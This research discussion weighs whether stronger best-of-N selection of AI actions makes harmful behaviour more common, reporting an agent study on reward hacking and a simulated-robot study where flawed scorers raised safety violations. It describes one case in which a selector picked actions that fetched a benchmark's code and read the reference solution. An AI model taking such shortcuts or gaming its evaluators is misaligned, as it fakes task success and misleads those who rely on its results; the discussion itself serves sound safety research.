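If selecting on outcomes is dangerous in itself, stronger selection should produce more of the behaviour people worry about. Two studies from November 2026 measured something close to this.

Bhandari and colleagues checked whether their selector favoured reward hacking, or satisfying the test without doing the task, for example by editing the test file. They had prompted the selector to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress, so it was judging actions by what they would lead to. Another model examined all 2,300 successful attempts and found 17 cases. The rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it. There were nine cases with four candidates per turn and four with eight, so reward hacking didn't increase with more candidates.

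In one case, however, the selector itself chose the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and one candidate action tried to reach the public website that hosts the benchmark's code. The selector picked this action on the reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. It then picked actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution. The agent had proposed these steps, but they were carried out because the selector ranked them highest for progress.

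The overall result is reassuring for selection at this strength but is less informative about much stronger selection. An attempt with 35 turns and eight candidates per turn generates 280 candidate actions. If the model proposed a particular harmful action once in 10,000 candidates, that action would appear in only about 3% of attempts, and the selector would still have to choose it.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested up to 75 candidates on a simulated robot that had to move objects without touching obstacles or human hands. For each candidate, a scorer predicted the next few movements and weighted safety and progress equally. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the scorer's predictions, for example by making the arm respond too strongly to commands.

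| Tasks and scorer | Candidates | Completed safely | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, accurate scorer | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 49.8% | 10.3% to 4.5% |
| All 60 tasks, flawed scorers | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 47.0% | 10.3% to 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near humans, arm too responsive | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |

With an accurate scorer, stronger selection on outcomes made the robot safer, because the score included safety. Flawed scorers also helped slightly on average, but on some tasks a larger pool made results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the general pattern, in which stronger selection keeps raising the scores of the selected answers but, past some point, lowers their true quality.

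Khattar and colleagues also tested the mixed method, keeping only the actions that the scorer predicted to be safe and then choosing the one with the best progress. With noisy predictions of where objects would be, the method chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The larger pool contained more unsafe actions that the scorer predicted to be safe, and no rule based on the same predictions could have detected them.

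One advantage of an outside loop is that the scoring rule can be replaced without retraining the robot, but doing so helped only in some cases. On the hardest tasks near humans, new weights for safety and progress turned the fall from 82% to 70% into a rise from 80% to 86%. The same weights made little difference across 57 tasks held out from the adjustment. For an arm that responded too weakly, reweighting made both safety and completion worse.

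These failures came from prediction errors. They show that choosing the best of many predicted outcomes favours predictions that are too optimistic, which is a more ordinary risk than the one Yudkowsky describes. The robot did not acquire resources or resist correction, so the results don't confirm his account of why strong search is dangerous.

A more direct test would keep the same model, increase both the difficulty of the tasks and the number of candidates, and compare a selector that ranks plans by predicted success with one that ranks them by properties a program can read from the text. Researchers would then count steps that no task required and no score rewarded, such as gaining extra access or avoiding supervision. If Yudkowsky is right, selecting for predicted success should make such steps more common on hard tasks, whatever the tasks are about. On Ngo's view, the increase should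 be much smaller if training never rewarded that behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, already reports agents that game their evaluators over several steps, but this evidence alone can't separate the effect of selection from habits learned in training.

Researchers could also train a model on proofs alone and measure whether it got better at planning actions in the world. A large improvement would support Yudkowsky's suspicion that the skills overlap. If the model became an outstanding mathematician but remained a poor planner, that would support Ngo. An olympiad gold medal can't distinguish between these cases, because the olympiad tests only proofs.
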